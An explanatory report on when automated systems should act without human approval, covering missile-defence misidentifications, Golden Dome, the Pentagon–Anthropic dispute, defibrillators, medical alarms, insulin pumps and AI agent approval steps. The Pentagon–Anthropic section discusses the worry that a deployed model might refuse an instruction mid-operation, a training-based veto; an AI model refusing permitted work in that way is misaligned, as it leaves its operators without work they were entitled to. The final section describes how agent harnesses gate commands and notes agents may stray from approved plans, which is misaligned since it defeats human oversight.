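On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had the Aegis combat system, but its captain, Will Rogers, made the decision to fire. The system's data about the airliner were correct.

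US Navy investigators led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the ship's recordings with the crew's memories. Aegis had tracked the airliner climbing steadily at about 380 knots, but crew members in the dim combat information center reported that it was descending and speeding up toward them. One of them also reported an IFF code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, although the airliner was transmitting a civilian code. The investigators thought his equipment was probably still pointed at the airport in Bandar Abbas, which the Iranian military also used, and had picked up a different aircraft. Another sailor looked for the flight in a timetable and missed it.

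Rogers was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and remembered the attack on the Stark 14 months earlier. His crew's radio warnings to the aircraft went unanswered. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds to decide after learning that the aircraft might be a threat. The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

Rogers had more than three times as long to decide as the Patriot crew who hit the Tornado, but he also fired by mistake, so having more time doesn't guarantee a better decision. The inquiry suggested that stress had led members of Rogers's crew to fit what they saw to the attack they expected. Each mistaken report also made the next one easier to believe. Rogers could have looked at the recorded altitude, but during a gun battle he relied on what people told him.

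Whether automatic mode would have saved the airliner depends on the firing criteria. Aegis's data showed the aircraft climbing, but the system would still have fired if the crew had set it to fire at any unidentified aircraft that came within a certain distance. The Tornado is a better comparison. The machine mislabeled the Tornado and people mislabeled the airliner, but in both cases the person who approved the shot had no separate check that might have caught the mistake.

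Similar mistakes still happen. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile. Both aviators ejected and survived.

Crews can also fail to fire at a real threat. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) describes the attack on Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, in January 2024. An enemy drone arrived while a friendly one was returning. Nobody fired, and the enemy drone killed three soldiers and wounded more than 40. Better classification helps in both cases, whereas making crews more reluctant to shoot would have helped the Tornado but made an attack like this one more likely to succeed.

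### When there are too many missiles

So far, the difficulty has been deciding about one object in time. In a large attack, an operator may have enough time for any single missile and still be unable to deal with all of them. The number of separate approvals that a crew can give is at most

operators × time available ÷ time per approval

An operator who has two minutes and needs ten seconds to approve each shot can approve 12. If 60 missiles arrive together, the operator will not have time to approve shots at the other 48. Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in one night in April 2024, over 100 of them ballistic missiles.

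Five operators could handle 60 approvals if they split them perfectly, but they would draw on the same stock of interceptors. Two might send interceptors after the same missile while a third finds that none are left. Some weapons are also slow to move from one target to the next. A laser has to stay on each drone for several seconds, as Gopalaswamy and Dant point out, so somebody has to decide the order as well as the targets.

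False alarms become more harmful too. Suppose an enemy launches 10 missiles and 40 decoys, and the defender has 12 interceptors that never miss. With perfect classification, the defender would stop all 10 missiles and have two interceptors left. If the software recognizes nine of the missiles and mistakes eight decoys for missiles, it has 17 apparent targets. With no way to rank them, the defender would on average stop 12 × 9/17, or about 6.4, of the missiles. The harm from firing at a decoy (F) then far exceeds the price of an interceptor, because that interceptor might have stopped a real missile. An operator who spent ten seconds on each of the 17 targets would need almost three minutes to identify the decoys.

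An operator with plenty of interceptors can consider each missile separately, but when interceptors are scarce, whether to shoot at one missile depends on where the others are heading, which launchers can reach them and what may come next. Deciding on shots one at a time can then produce a bad defense even if each decision looks sensible, because approving an early shot may use up the only interceptor that could have protected a hospital. When the goal is to defend a whole region, choosing which missiles to engage is therefore part of deciding how to defend it.

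A person can still decide what to protect first, how many interceptors to hold back and which kinds of object the system may shoot at. Those choices involve values, and a commander can make them before an attack or a few times during one. The software can then work out the individual shots. Because no person checks how each object is classified, this arrangement is only as reliable as the classification.

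### Golden Dome and the threat that accelerates

The United States is planning a missile shield for the whole country, called Golden Dome, that would pose this problem on a much larger scale. It would have sensors and weapons on land, at sea, in the air and in orbit. The Pentagon projects a budget of $180 billion, and some independent estimates exceed $1 trillion, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). The first large tests focused on command-and-control software and the links between sensors and weapons. As of August 2026, Congress had not yet approved the money needed for further testing.

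General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, said on September 14, 2026, that it can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime. As the threat accelerates, he said, "we can move more and more toward more and more automation".

Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome and agree that no human chain of command could handle thousands of tracks in a fast attack. But they ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which shots the system may then take by itself, and what happens if an enemy learns how to trigger this change in authority. They think these questions are mainly about authority and that the government should settle them in written rules before it deploys the first interceptor. The contracts so far have bought interceptors, satellites and launches, but they found none for the rules that connect a sensor to a weapon, or for testing those rules.

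Their question matters because changing the mode is itself a go decision, and it covers every engagement that follows. If software changes the mode after counting enough incoming tracks, a fault that produces false tracks would also remove from the decision the people who might notice the error. Having a person change the mode takes time as well.

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes around half an hour to reach the United States from Asia, which may be long enough for a commander to switch the later layers of the defense to automatic. Interceptors in orbit have much less time because they have to hit the missile while its engines are still burning, and a solid-fueled ICBM burns for about three minutes. If the sensors need 45 seconds to establish a track and the interceptor needs two minutes to reach the missile, 15 seconds remain for all human decisions.

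So full human control in peacetime would make this layer nearly useless against a surprise attack. Commanders could turn on automatic firing when a crisis begins, but crises can last for months, and a nervous country is also more likely to misread a launch. Guetlein's description leaves this choice open.

Gopalaswamy and Dant suggest Israel's civil defense warnings as a model. These go out within seconds of a radar detection, under rules that officials wrote in advance and have used in thousands of real launches. The warnings are a good example of preparation, but they are an easier case than deciding to fire an interceptor. A false siren sends people to a shelter unnecessarily, whereas a false interception may destroy something. Israel has also had far more practice with rockets than anyone will get with ICBMs.

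### Is space a low-risk place to automate?

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, thinks missile defense in space is one of the easier cases for automation. In March 2026, he described a scenario in which the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports his argument that a human operator might not be able to make out the target, while an automatic response would carry little risk "because it's in space" and aimed at something attacking.

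There are good reasons to let the system fire without asking a person first. Space has few bystanders, and the missile might carry a nuclear warhead. By the earlier comparison, if the loss from a successful attack (L) is 1,000 times the harm from a mistaken shot (F), firing is better than not firing even when the chance that the threat is real (p) is only about 0.1%. Asking a person would then mostly add delay.

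But calling the target an attacker assumes that the system has classified it correctly. In 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missile launches that turned out to be sunlight reflecting off clouds. An officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false. An interceptor fired in response would have hit nothing, so Michael is right that this kind of mistake needn't be a disaster.

The problem is worse when the object is real but harmless. In 1995, Russian radar operators briefly thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile. Rockets carrying satellites or astronauts also produce bright plumes, and a system with 15 seconds to decide may not see enough of a rocket's path to tell where it is going. Countries can reduce this danger by announcing launches, though a defender might not trust an announcement from an enemy during a crisis.

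Most fragments of a destroyed ICBM soon fall back to Earth because the missile doesn't reach orbital speed. However, hitting the booster may leave the warhead intact, and it could land short of its target in a country outside the conflict. Destroying a satellite by mistake would create a much bigger debris problem. When China destroyed one of its own satellites in a 2007 test, it left more than 3,000 trackable pieces in orbit.

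Escalation could do the most harm. Shooting down another country's satellite launch or test missile might look like the start of a war. An enemy that sees American interceptors leaving their orbits may not be able to tell whether they are heading for a missile or a satellite. Rivals have more reason to fear an attack on their satellites because Air Force Secretary Troy Meink confirmed, on the day Guetlein spoke, that the United States already has weapons in orbit for what the military calls space control.

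Firing an orbiting interceptor at a decoy may also leave a gap in coverage until another arrives, because each interceptor can reach a launch site only during part of each pass. An enemy who knows that the system fires automatically could launch cheap rockets to open such a gap before launching the real missiles.

Michael's example also doesn't fit his explanation very well. Hypersonic glide vehicles spend much of their flight in the upper atmosphere, so the interception might not happen in space.

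The low-risk claim is most convincing during an obvious large attack, when nearly every track is real and hesitation could be catastrophic. It is least convincing for a single unexplained launch in peacetime, because the threat is unlikely to be real and a mistake could start the war that the shield is meant to prevent. The defender could also leave a lone launch to the later layers of defense, which allows time to ask someone.

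Michael's second scenario is a laser that shoots down drones attacking a base where soldiers are asleep. In some ways this is a better case for automation than the one in space, because although the system might destroy a returning friendly drone, as could have happened at Tower 22, that would cost money but kill nobody. The base would still have to keep the laser away from aircraft with people on board.

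### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Michael's 90-second scenario became public through a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The military had used Claude since 2024 under terms that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, among other uses. In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

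In February, Anthropic's chief executive set out the company's position that fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involvement, may prove critical to national defense (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). But he wrote that today's leading AI models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them and that the necessary guardrails don't exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving their reliability, but he said the Pentagon had not accepted. A week later, he added that operational decisions belong to the military and that the company's two exceptions concerned broad areas of use (Amodei, 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*).

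The two sides disagree about what Anthropic said in private when Michael raised missile defense:

| Who gives the account | What they say happened |
|---|---|
| Michael, in a sworn declaration | At a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call in real time to get an exception |
| Michael, in an interview | Anthropic said a 90-second hypersonic attack might qualify as an exception, but to call each time |
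| An unnamed defense official | Asked in January about shooting down an ICBM, Amodei said the Pentagon could call and they would work it out |
| Anthropic | The official's account is "patently false", and the company had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defense |

The sworn declaration appears in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Pirate Wires (2026) published the interview, in which Michael added that 20 people in the room could confirm his version. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* reports the official's account and Anthropic's denial. The declaration, the interview and the official's account come from the Pentagon's side. They differ on the date and the type of missile, so they may describe more than one conversation.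 The judge found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

If Anthropic did ask for a phone call, the arrangement could not have worked. Tracking the missile and flying the interceptor to it would use part of the 90 seconds, leaving hardly enough time to reach the right person. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power" over military operations. A mandatory call would be closer to requiring the company's consent, which is worse than a veto when there is so little time.

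The accounts agree on more than the dispute suggests. Michael himself says that Anthropic was willing to make exceptions for drone swarms and hypersonic missiles. SecurityWeek reports that he complained he couldn't predict everything the military might need AI for over the next 20 years. This is a reasonable objection to any list of permitted uses, because someone will forget a case and the military might not discover the omission until it is under attack.

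Allowing every lawful use solves that problem but doesn't address Anthropic's worry about reliability, since a lawful shot can still hit the wrong target. Michael told Pirate Wires that AI might distinguish a warhead from a decoy and choose which weapon to use. Choosing a weapon is part of deciding how to act, and software has made that kind of choice for years. Telling warheads from decoys is a classification task, and the Patriot failed at classification in 2003. Michael doesn't explain in these interviews why a general-purpose model like Claude would do it better than software built for the purpose, and Amodei's statement includes no test results for this task. Either would be more useful in deciding whether to automate the shot than the argument over the phone call is.

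The Pentagon also worried that a model might refuse an instruction during an operation. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), Michael recalls realizing how dependent the military was on one supplier, whose software might go down or refuse at a critical moment. The California court found that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. That finding addresses the fear of a remote shutdown, but it doesn't rule out a refusal that comes from the model's training. Such a refusal would give an unplanned veto to a machine that was meant to decide only how to act. The military can test the model for such refusals beforehand, and would need to do so for any supplier.

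In March 2026, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, which shut it out of defense work. The courts have split over the two designations. On August 27, a judge in San Francisco struck down one of them and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also blocked the president's order that all federal agencies stop using Claude, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

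On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has overturned three major rulings that favored the executive branch since 2018.

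## When should a medical device alert a clinician, and when should it treat?

A medical device should treat a patient on its own when waiting for a person would do more harm than the occasional wrong treatment. When a heart stops pumping, a delay of a few minutes can be fatal, so some devices deliver a shock themselves and others leave a bystander little to decide. Most other problems in a hospital give staff time to check the patient, so a monitor sounds an alarm instead. But most of those alarms need no action, and staff may respond more slowly as the number of alarms grows.

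Devices for heart patients cover the whole range:

| Device | Who decides whether to treat | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Ward monitor | Staff, who also decide how | The patient goes untreated |
| Semi-automatic external defibrillator | The device permits or blocks a shock, and a bystander presses the button | No shock |
| Fully automatic external defibrillator | The device, after a spoken warning | It shocks |
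| Wearable defibrillator | The device, unless the patient presses buttons to stop it | It shocks |
| Implanted defibrillator | The device, using settings chosen by a doctor | It treats |

### How fast the chance of survival falls

In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's main chambers quiver instead of pumping, and the patient loses consciousness within seconds. An electric shock can stop the chaotic activity and let a normal rhythm return. Survival falls by 7 to 10% for each minute without a shock, or by 3 to 4% if someone is giving CPR, according to *Hands-On Defibrillation Skills of Pediatric Acute Care Providers*. At those rates, a four-minute wait without CPR lowers the chance of survival by about 30 to 40 percentage points.

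One reason is that a delayed shock is less likely to work. *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination* followed 3,723 patients in an Amsterdam registry. The first shock ended the fibrillation in 93% of patients when it came within six minutes of the emergency call. That share fell as the delay grew, to 75% among the patients who waited longest.

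According to the US cardiac arrest registry CARES, 47.1% of patients in 2023 survived to leave the hospital if a bystander gave the first shock, compared with 27.9% if an ambulance crew did. These figures don't adjust for differences between patients, and people who collapse in front of a bystander with a defibrillator probably have better chances anyway. Bystanders gave the first shock to only 5.4% of patients shocked before reaching the hospital. Getting a defibrillator to the patient is therefore a much bigger problem than the second or so it takes to press the button.

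### What does the bystander's button press decide?

A semi-automatic defibrillator analyzes the heart rhythm through two pads on the patient's chest. If a shock could help, the device charges itself to a preset energy and tells the bystander to press the shock button. If not, the button does nothing. *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator* calls such a device "automated" and uses "automatic" for one that shocks without an operator.

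A bystander has no good way to check the device's reading of the heart rhythm but can see whether anyone is touching the patient, so pressing the button mainly confirms that everyone is clear. *Semi vs fully automatic Defibrillator*, a buying guide from the British first-aid charity St John Ambulance, adds that the button can reassure rescuers who worry about shocking someone by accident.

The bystander makes a more important decision earlier, by judging that someone has collapsed and attaching the defibrillator pads. A person who has collapsed is much more likely to have a dangerous heart rhythm, though the bystander hasn't diagnosed it.

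Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues (2017), in *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, checked 1,114 recordings from real emergencies. The defibrillators advised a shock 1,091 times and were wrong 44 times, more often because of how people used them than because of a device fault. Only two of those 44 errors involved a shock that changed the patient's heart rhythm.

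In 59 cases, the patient never received the advised shock. The operator failed to deliver it 33 times, someone removed the device 17 times, and the operator pressed the off button eight times. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| Device's advice to shock | Times given | No shock delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,047 | 41 |
| Wrong | 44 | 18 |

Because of the human step, patients missed 41 shocks they needed and avoided 18 they didn't need. Nearly all of those 18 would probably have been harmless. They also aren't good evidence of human judgment, since someone may remove a defibrillator because the patient has woken up. Zijlstra and colleagues conclude that fully automatic models might prevent most of the errors in their study, although no model can deliver a shock after someone has removed it.

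### Are fully automatic models faster or safer?

Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, tested 236 new medical students on a manikin. Half used a semi-automatic defibrillator and half used the same model in fully automatic mode. The students repeated the test a week later, after a 15-minute lecture.

| Result | Semi-automatic | Fully automatic |
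|---|---|---|
| Seconds to first shock, untrained | 77.5 | 85.2 |
| Seconds to first shock, after the lecture | 55.0 | 59.6 |
| Delivered a shock safely, untrained | 92.4% | 95.8% |
| Delivered a shock safely, after the lecture | 95.8% | 97.5% |

The automatic mode was slower partly because it delivered the shock three seconds after the semi-automatic mode would have been ready. In the second test, three students failed to deliver a shock with the automatic device because they looked for a shock button and switched the device off. They did this even though they had used the same device a week before, so a fully automatic model needs to make it very clear that the user has nothing to press.

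These students were alone with the manikin. *Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation by untrained lay rescuers* (2008) describes a harder test in which a bystander was touching the manikin's arm. Both the rescuer and the bystander stayed clear of the shock in 34% of cases with the fully automatic model and 18% with the semi-automatic one. The researchers suggest that the fully automatic model's extra spoken instructions helped, and that people using the semi-automatic one paid less attention to the bystander.

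In another simulation, reported in *Can Mobile Videocall Assist Laypersons' Use of Automated External Defibrillators?*, 85 of 90 laypeople didn't clear others away before giving the shock. So people often skip the one check the button is supposed to prompt. These were all exercises with manikins, and people may be more careful in a real emergency. But the studies give little reason to think the button makes a defibrillator safer.

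### Shocking people who may be awake

Some hospitals have tried leaving a fully automatic defibrillator attached to patients throughout their stay. Nobody then has to notice that a patient has collapsed, decide whether to act, or press a button to deliver the shock.

*Automated external cardioverter defibrillation monitoring in cardiac arrest* (Ali, Bloom and colleagues, 2008) reported early results from a trial in which 95 patients wore an automated external cardioverter defibrillator. The device waited 30 seconds before treating a dangerous rhythm, in case the rhythm stopped by itself. It shocked the one patient who had a lasting arrhythmia after 47 seconds, while emergency teams in other parts of the hospital took an average of 230 seconds. A three-minute delay lowers survival by roughly ten percentage points even with CPR, but a single patient can't show how much the device would help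 others.

The device also gave two patients shocks they didn't need. One was eating an apple when the device detected fibrillation, although a separate monitor showed a normal rhythm. The other triggered the shock deliberately. The paper's abstract reports no inappropriate shocks, but the results section describes both. Neither patient had further complications, but two unneeded shocks to one needed shock is a much worse ratio than in the study of bystanders, where the patients had already collapsed.

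A wearable defibrillator warns the patient before it delivers a shock, and the patient can press buttons to hold the shock off. A conscious patient can usually do this and an unconscious one can't, so a lack of response is evidence that the patient needs the shock, though with other machines it is rarely this informative.

Wearers sometimes fail to cancel an unnecessary shock, for example because they sleep through the warning. In *Experience With the Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator in Patients at High Risk*, 26 of 6,043 patients (0.4%) received a shock that wasn't for a treatable arrhythmia. In 13 of those cases, the device had misread the rhythm and the patient hadn't pressed the buttons to cancel the shock. Of the patients shocked for a dangerous rhythm, 93% were alive 24 hours later.

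### How long should an implanted defibrillator wait?

An implanted defibrillator has a wire inside the heart and can treat a fast rhythm with either a shock or pacing, a burst of small, usually painless pulses meant to interrupt the rhythm. A doctor decides beforehand which heart rates the device should treat and how long they have to last, and the device then delivers treatment without anyone approving it at the time. This is an advance authorization, a go decision made beforehand for a class of cases.

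The device can mistake a fast rhythm from the heart's upper chambers for a more dangerous one from the lower chambers. According to *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)*, an unneeded shock can be traumatic, and patients who receive one are more likely to die. The shocks may contribute to the higher risk of death, but patients who get them also tend to have other heart problems.

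The MADIT-RIT trial tested whether settings that trigger treatment less readily would be better. Arthur Moss and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. The patients were all at high risk of a dangerous heart rhythm but had not yet had one.

| Setting | Which heart rates it treats, and after how long | Patients who received inappropriate therapy | Deaths |
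|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional (514 patients) | 170–199 beats per minute after 2.5 seconds; 200 or more after 1 second | 20% | 34 (6.6%) |
| High-rate (500 patients) | 200 or more after 2.5 seconds | 4% | 16 (3.2%) |
| Delayed (486 patients) | 170–199 after 60 seconds; 200–249 after 12 seconds; 250 or more after 2.5 seconds | 5% | 21 (4.3%) |

Inappropriate therapy here means pacing or a shock for a rhythm that didn't come from the lower chambers. Both new settings reduced it by more than three quarters. The high-rate setting also reduced the risk of death by 55%. The delayed setting reduced that risk by 44%, but this result was not quite statistically significant.

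The share of patients treated for correctly identified rhythms also fell, from 22% with the conventional setting to 9% with the high-rate setting and 6% with the delayed one, apparently without making patients worse off. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) takes this as a sign that many of the slower arrhythmias end by themselves. A device can therefore identify a rhythm correctly and still treat someone who would have recovered without help.

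It is less clear why fewer patients died. The American College of Cardiology suggests that unnecessary pacing may be harmful, but calls the mortality results a hypothesis for further study. Only 71 patients died in the whole trial, which a defibrillator manufacturer funded. The result also applies only to patients with no previous dangerous arrhythmia.

In an editorial quoted in *AHA*, Stuart's news report on the trial, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff advised doctors to follow the principle of "waiting for certainty of detection", and accepted that devices would then miss some important arrhythmias. In 2015, an international group of specialists recommended longer waits and higher rate thresholds for patients like these.

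Nobody can answer a device's question on behalf of an unconscious patient, but the device can often get more information by waiting. At 180 beats per minute, the delayed setting waited one minute before treating, because the patient could probably tolerate the wait and the fast rhythm might stop on its own. At 260 beats per minute, it waited only 2.5 seconds.

### Why an accurate detector can give mostly false alarms

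A detector that is rarely wrong can still produce mostly false alarms if the condition it looks for is rare. Let b be the share of checks in which the patient has the condition, s the chance that the detector then gives an alarm, and f the chance that it gives an alarm when the condition is absent. Then

share of alarms that are real = bs ÷ [bs + (1 − b)f]

This share is the p in the earlier cost comparison, the chance that a threat is real.

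In the emergencies that Zijlstra and colleagues studied, about 32% of checks involved a rhythm that needed a shock. The defibrillators detected 98% of those rhythms and wrongly advised a shock in 2% of the other checks. With these figures, the formula shows that 96% of the advice to shock was right.

Suppose a hospital used an equally accurate detector on patients in bed, and only one check in 1,000 involved such a rhythm. In 100,000 checks, the detector would catch 98 of the 100 real cases. It would also give about 1,998 false alarms, so fewer than 5% of its alarms would be real. To make half the alarms real, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%.

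The same detector is therefore good enough to control a shock after a bystander has attached the pads, but not when the patient is sitting up and eating.

### Alarm fatigue

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units for 31 days. Each bed produced an average of 187 audible alarms a day, or one about every eight minutes. Specialist nurses reviewed 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false.

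Only 32% of the ventricular fibrillation alarms were false, compared with 97% of those for an abnormally slow rhythm from the lower chambers. Brushing one's teeth can shake the electrodes enough to make the signal look like a deadly arrhythmia. A single patient produced 45% of the alarms the nurses reviewed, because the heart signal was weak in some of the monitor's channels. Another channel showed the signal clearly, so better software could have avoided many of those alarms.

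Other alarms were accurate but useless. If one unusual patient is left out, the monitors gave 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm from the heart's lower chambers. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment in the hospital. If the monitors had waited ten seconds, they would have given 25 alarms instead of 168, including one for each of the 12 serious episodes. The delayed setting in MADIT-RIT took much the same approach.

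Staff who hear this many alarms may stop reacting to them, which is called alarm fatigue. In 2010, a patient at a well-known US hospital died after repeated alarms for a low heart rate, and none of the staff on duty remembered hearing them.

*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* used video to time how quickly 36 nurses at a children's hospital responded to alarms. Only 12.9% of alarms about patients' conditions in intensive care, and 1.0% on a general ward, needed action. It then estimated how long nurses took to check on a patient after a potentially critical alarm, given how many of that patient's recent alarms had needed no action.

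| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Minutes to respond, intensive care | Minutes to respond, general ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 |

On the ward, the slowest responses were much slower when there had been many recent alarms, but the median response time hardly changed. A quarter of alarms went unanswered for at least 57.6 minutes when there had been 80 or more recent ones, compared with 17.8 minutes when there had been fewer than 30.

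Alarm fatigue would explain this pattern, but the study was too small to rule out other causes, such as a heavier workload. The nurses may also have had good reason to be slower, since after 80 harmless alarms from the same patient, the next one was probably harmless too. A later study at the hospital found that nurses reached the 50 most critical alarms in about a minute on average, while the median for all alarms was 10.4 minutes, according to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017).

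Nurses can often tell which alarms are urgent, but they may miss a serious one that looks like the others. Someone who approves dozens of routine software requests a day could make the same mistake.

Hospitals can remove many useless alarms by adjusting the settings for each patient. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days, many of them because the heart rate hovered just above the default limit of 130. Drew and colleagues point out that the nurse could have raised that limit to 150 and silenced the irregular-rhythm alarm.

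### Do AI alerts change what happens to patients?

Newer hospital software uses machine learning to predict that a patient will deteriorate, sometimes hours ahead. Much of the research concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors treat with antibiotics and fluids. The software usually leaves staff to decide whether and how to treat. That is reasonable when they have hours to act, but an alert can help only if it changes what staff do.

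Some of these alerts are unreliable. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals adopted, caught only 33% of sepsis cases in an independent test, and only 12% of its alerts were correct, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review. If the model started treatment by itself, about seven out of eight patients it treated wouldn't have sepsis. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* also warn that early prediction could lead doctors to prescribe unnecessary antibiotics.

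Better alert systems seem to speed up treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review from August 2026, describes two randomized trials in patients with sepsis. In one, with 598 emergency patients, an alert reduced the median time from arrival to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of the hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. The system notified a pharmacist as well as flagging the patient's record, so the benefit may have come partly from prompting a particular person to act.

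In the other trial, at a Thai hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46, perhaps because the hospital was already giving them quickly.

It is harder to show that the alerts save lives. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which emergency departments with sepsis alerts had 19% lower mortality, but many studies of this kind don't assign patients at random. One such study examined TREWS, a system that monitored more than 590,000 patients at five hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians responded to its alerts within three hours than when they didn't. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* adds that TREWS was associated with a 1.85-hour reduction in the median time to the first antibiotic order.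 But clinicians may have responded faster to patients whose sepsis was more obvious or easier to treat, and the researchers could adjust only for differences that appeared in the records.

*Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a Korean study from May 2026, compared ordinary care with care that included AI alerts, as hospitals introduced the alerts at different times. Among 8,336 admissions with sepsis, deaths fell from 9.8% to 6.7%, and cardiac arrests on the ward fell from 1.7% to 1.1%. After adjustment, the relative reductions were 22% and 29%.

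If the alerts prevented those deaths, one would expect staff to have treated patients sooner. Intensive treatment began about 16 hours earlier and stronger antibiotics about 2.6 hours earlier, but both differences could be due to chance. The alerts may have helped in ways the study didn't measure, such as closer observation, or the hospitals may have been improving for other reasons. The evidence that sepsis alerts lead to earlier antibiotics is stronger than the evidence that they reduce deaths.

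### Insulin pumps that act between a patient's decisions

Automated insulin delivery lets an algorithm adjust doses without asking the patient because the decisions are too frequent, even though each one leaves enough time to ask. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin all day, and too much can be as dangerous as too little. A sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes, and the algorithm adjusts the dose from a pump. Asking the patient each time would mean up to 288 questions a day, many of them at night.

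The patient and clinician set the limits within which an automated insulin pump acts. They enter the usual background dose, the amount of insulin the patient needs for a given amount of carbohydrate, and how strongly extra insulin lowers the patient's glucose. The patient normally still enters meals into the pump, because injected insulin works more slowly than food raises glucose. The patient can also switch off the automatic mode.

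Control-IQ, a widely used system, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. In the version that researchers first tested in a large trial, it worked like this:

| Predicted glucose (mg/dL) | What the pump does |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | Stops background insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 | Reduces it |
| 112.5 to 160 | Keeps the programmed dose |
| Above 160 | Increases it |
| Above 180 | Can also give an extra dose, at most once an hour |

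The extra insulin dose is 60% of what the standard formula would give. The reduction leaves a margin for error, because a sensor that reads too high would otherwise make the pump deliver far too much insulin, which can't be removed once it is in the body.

Sue Brown and colleagues (2019) tested this system in a six-month trial of 168 people with type 1 diabetes. With automatic dosing, participants' time in the target range rose from 61% to 71%. It stayed at 59% in the comparison group, who had a sensor and a pump without full automation. The adjusted difference was about 2.6 hours a day. No one in either group had a severe low. One person using the automatic system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after the pump failed.

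The pump also has to give alarms for problems it can't fix, such as a blocked tube. Most pumps can't raise glucose if it keeps falling after they stop the insulin, so they have to wake the patient to eat something.

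## What should an AI agent ask a person to approve?

For most work, an AI agent should ask a person to approve its plan before it starts and its results when it finishes. In between, it should stop only before steps that are hard to undo or that go beyond what the person asked for. People often reject plans, but they approve nearly every individual command an agent shows them, and in one large test most people approved a dangerous one. Software now catches far more dangerous commands than people do, although it sometimes misjudges what the user agreed to.

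### How an approval step works

A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that carries out the model's requests. The model sends the harness a request, such as to edit a file or run a command. The harness checks the request against its rules and then runs it, blocks it or shows it to the user. If the user approves, the harness runs it and returns the output to the model, which sends its next request. A single task can take hundreds of these cycles.

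Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval steps of this kind in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined. An agent can ask about the same job in several ways, as in these examples for the server whose disk is filling up:

| What the person approves | What the request might say | What the person may still not know |
|---|---|---|
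| A plan | "Clear temporary files older than a week, then compress the logs" | The exact commands, and whether the agent will keep to the plan |
| A single command | "rm -rf /srv/tmp/old" | What is in the folder |
| A wider permission | "Always allow rm" | Every later use of the command |
| A consequence | "This deletes the only copy of the March results" | Whether the description is complete |
| A finished result | "Removed 312 files. Keep these changes?" | Whether something important was among the files |

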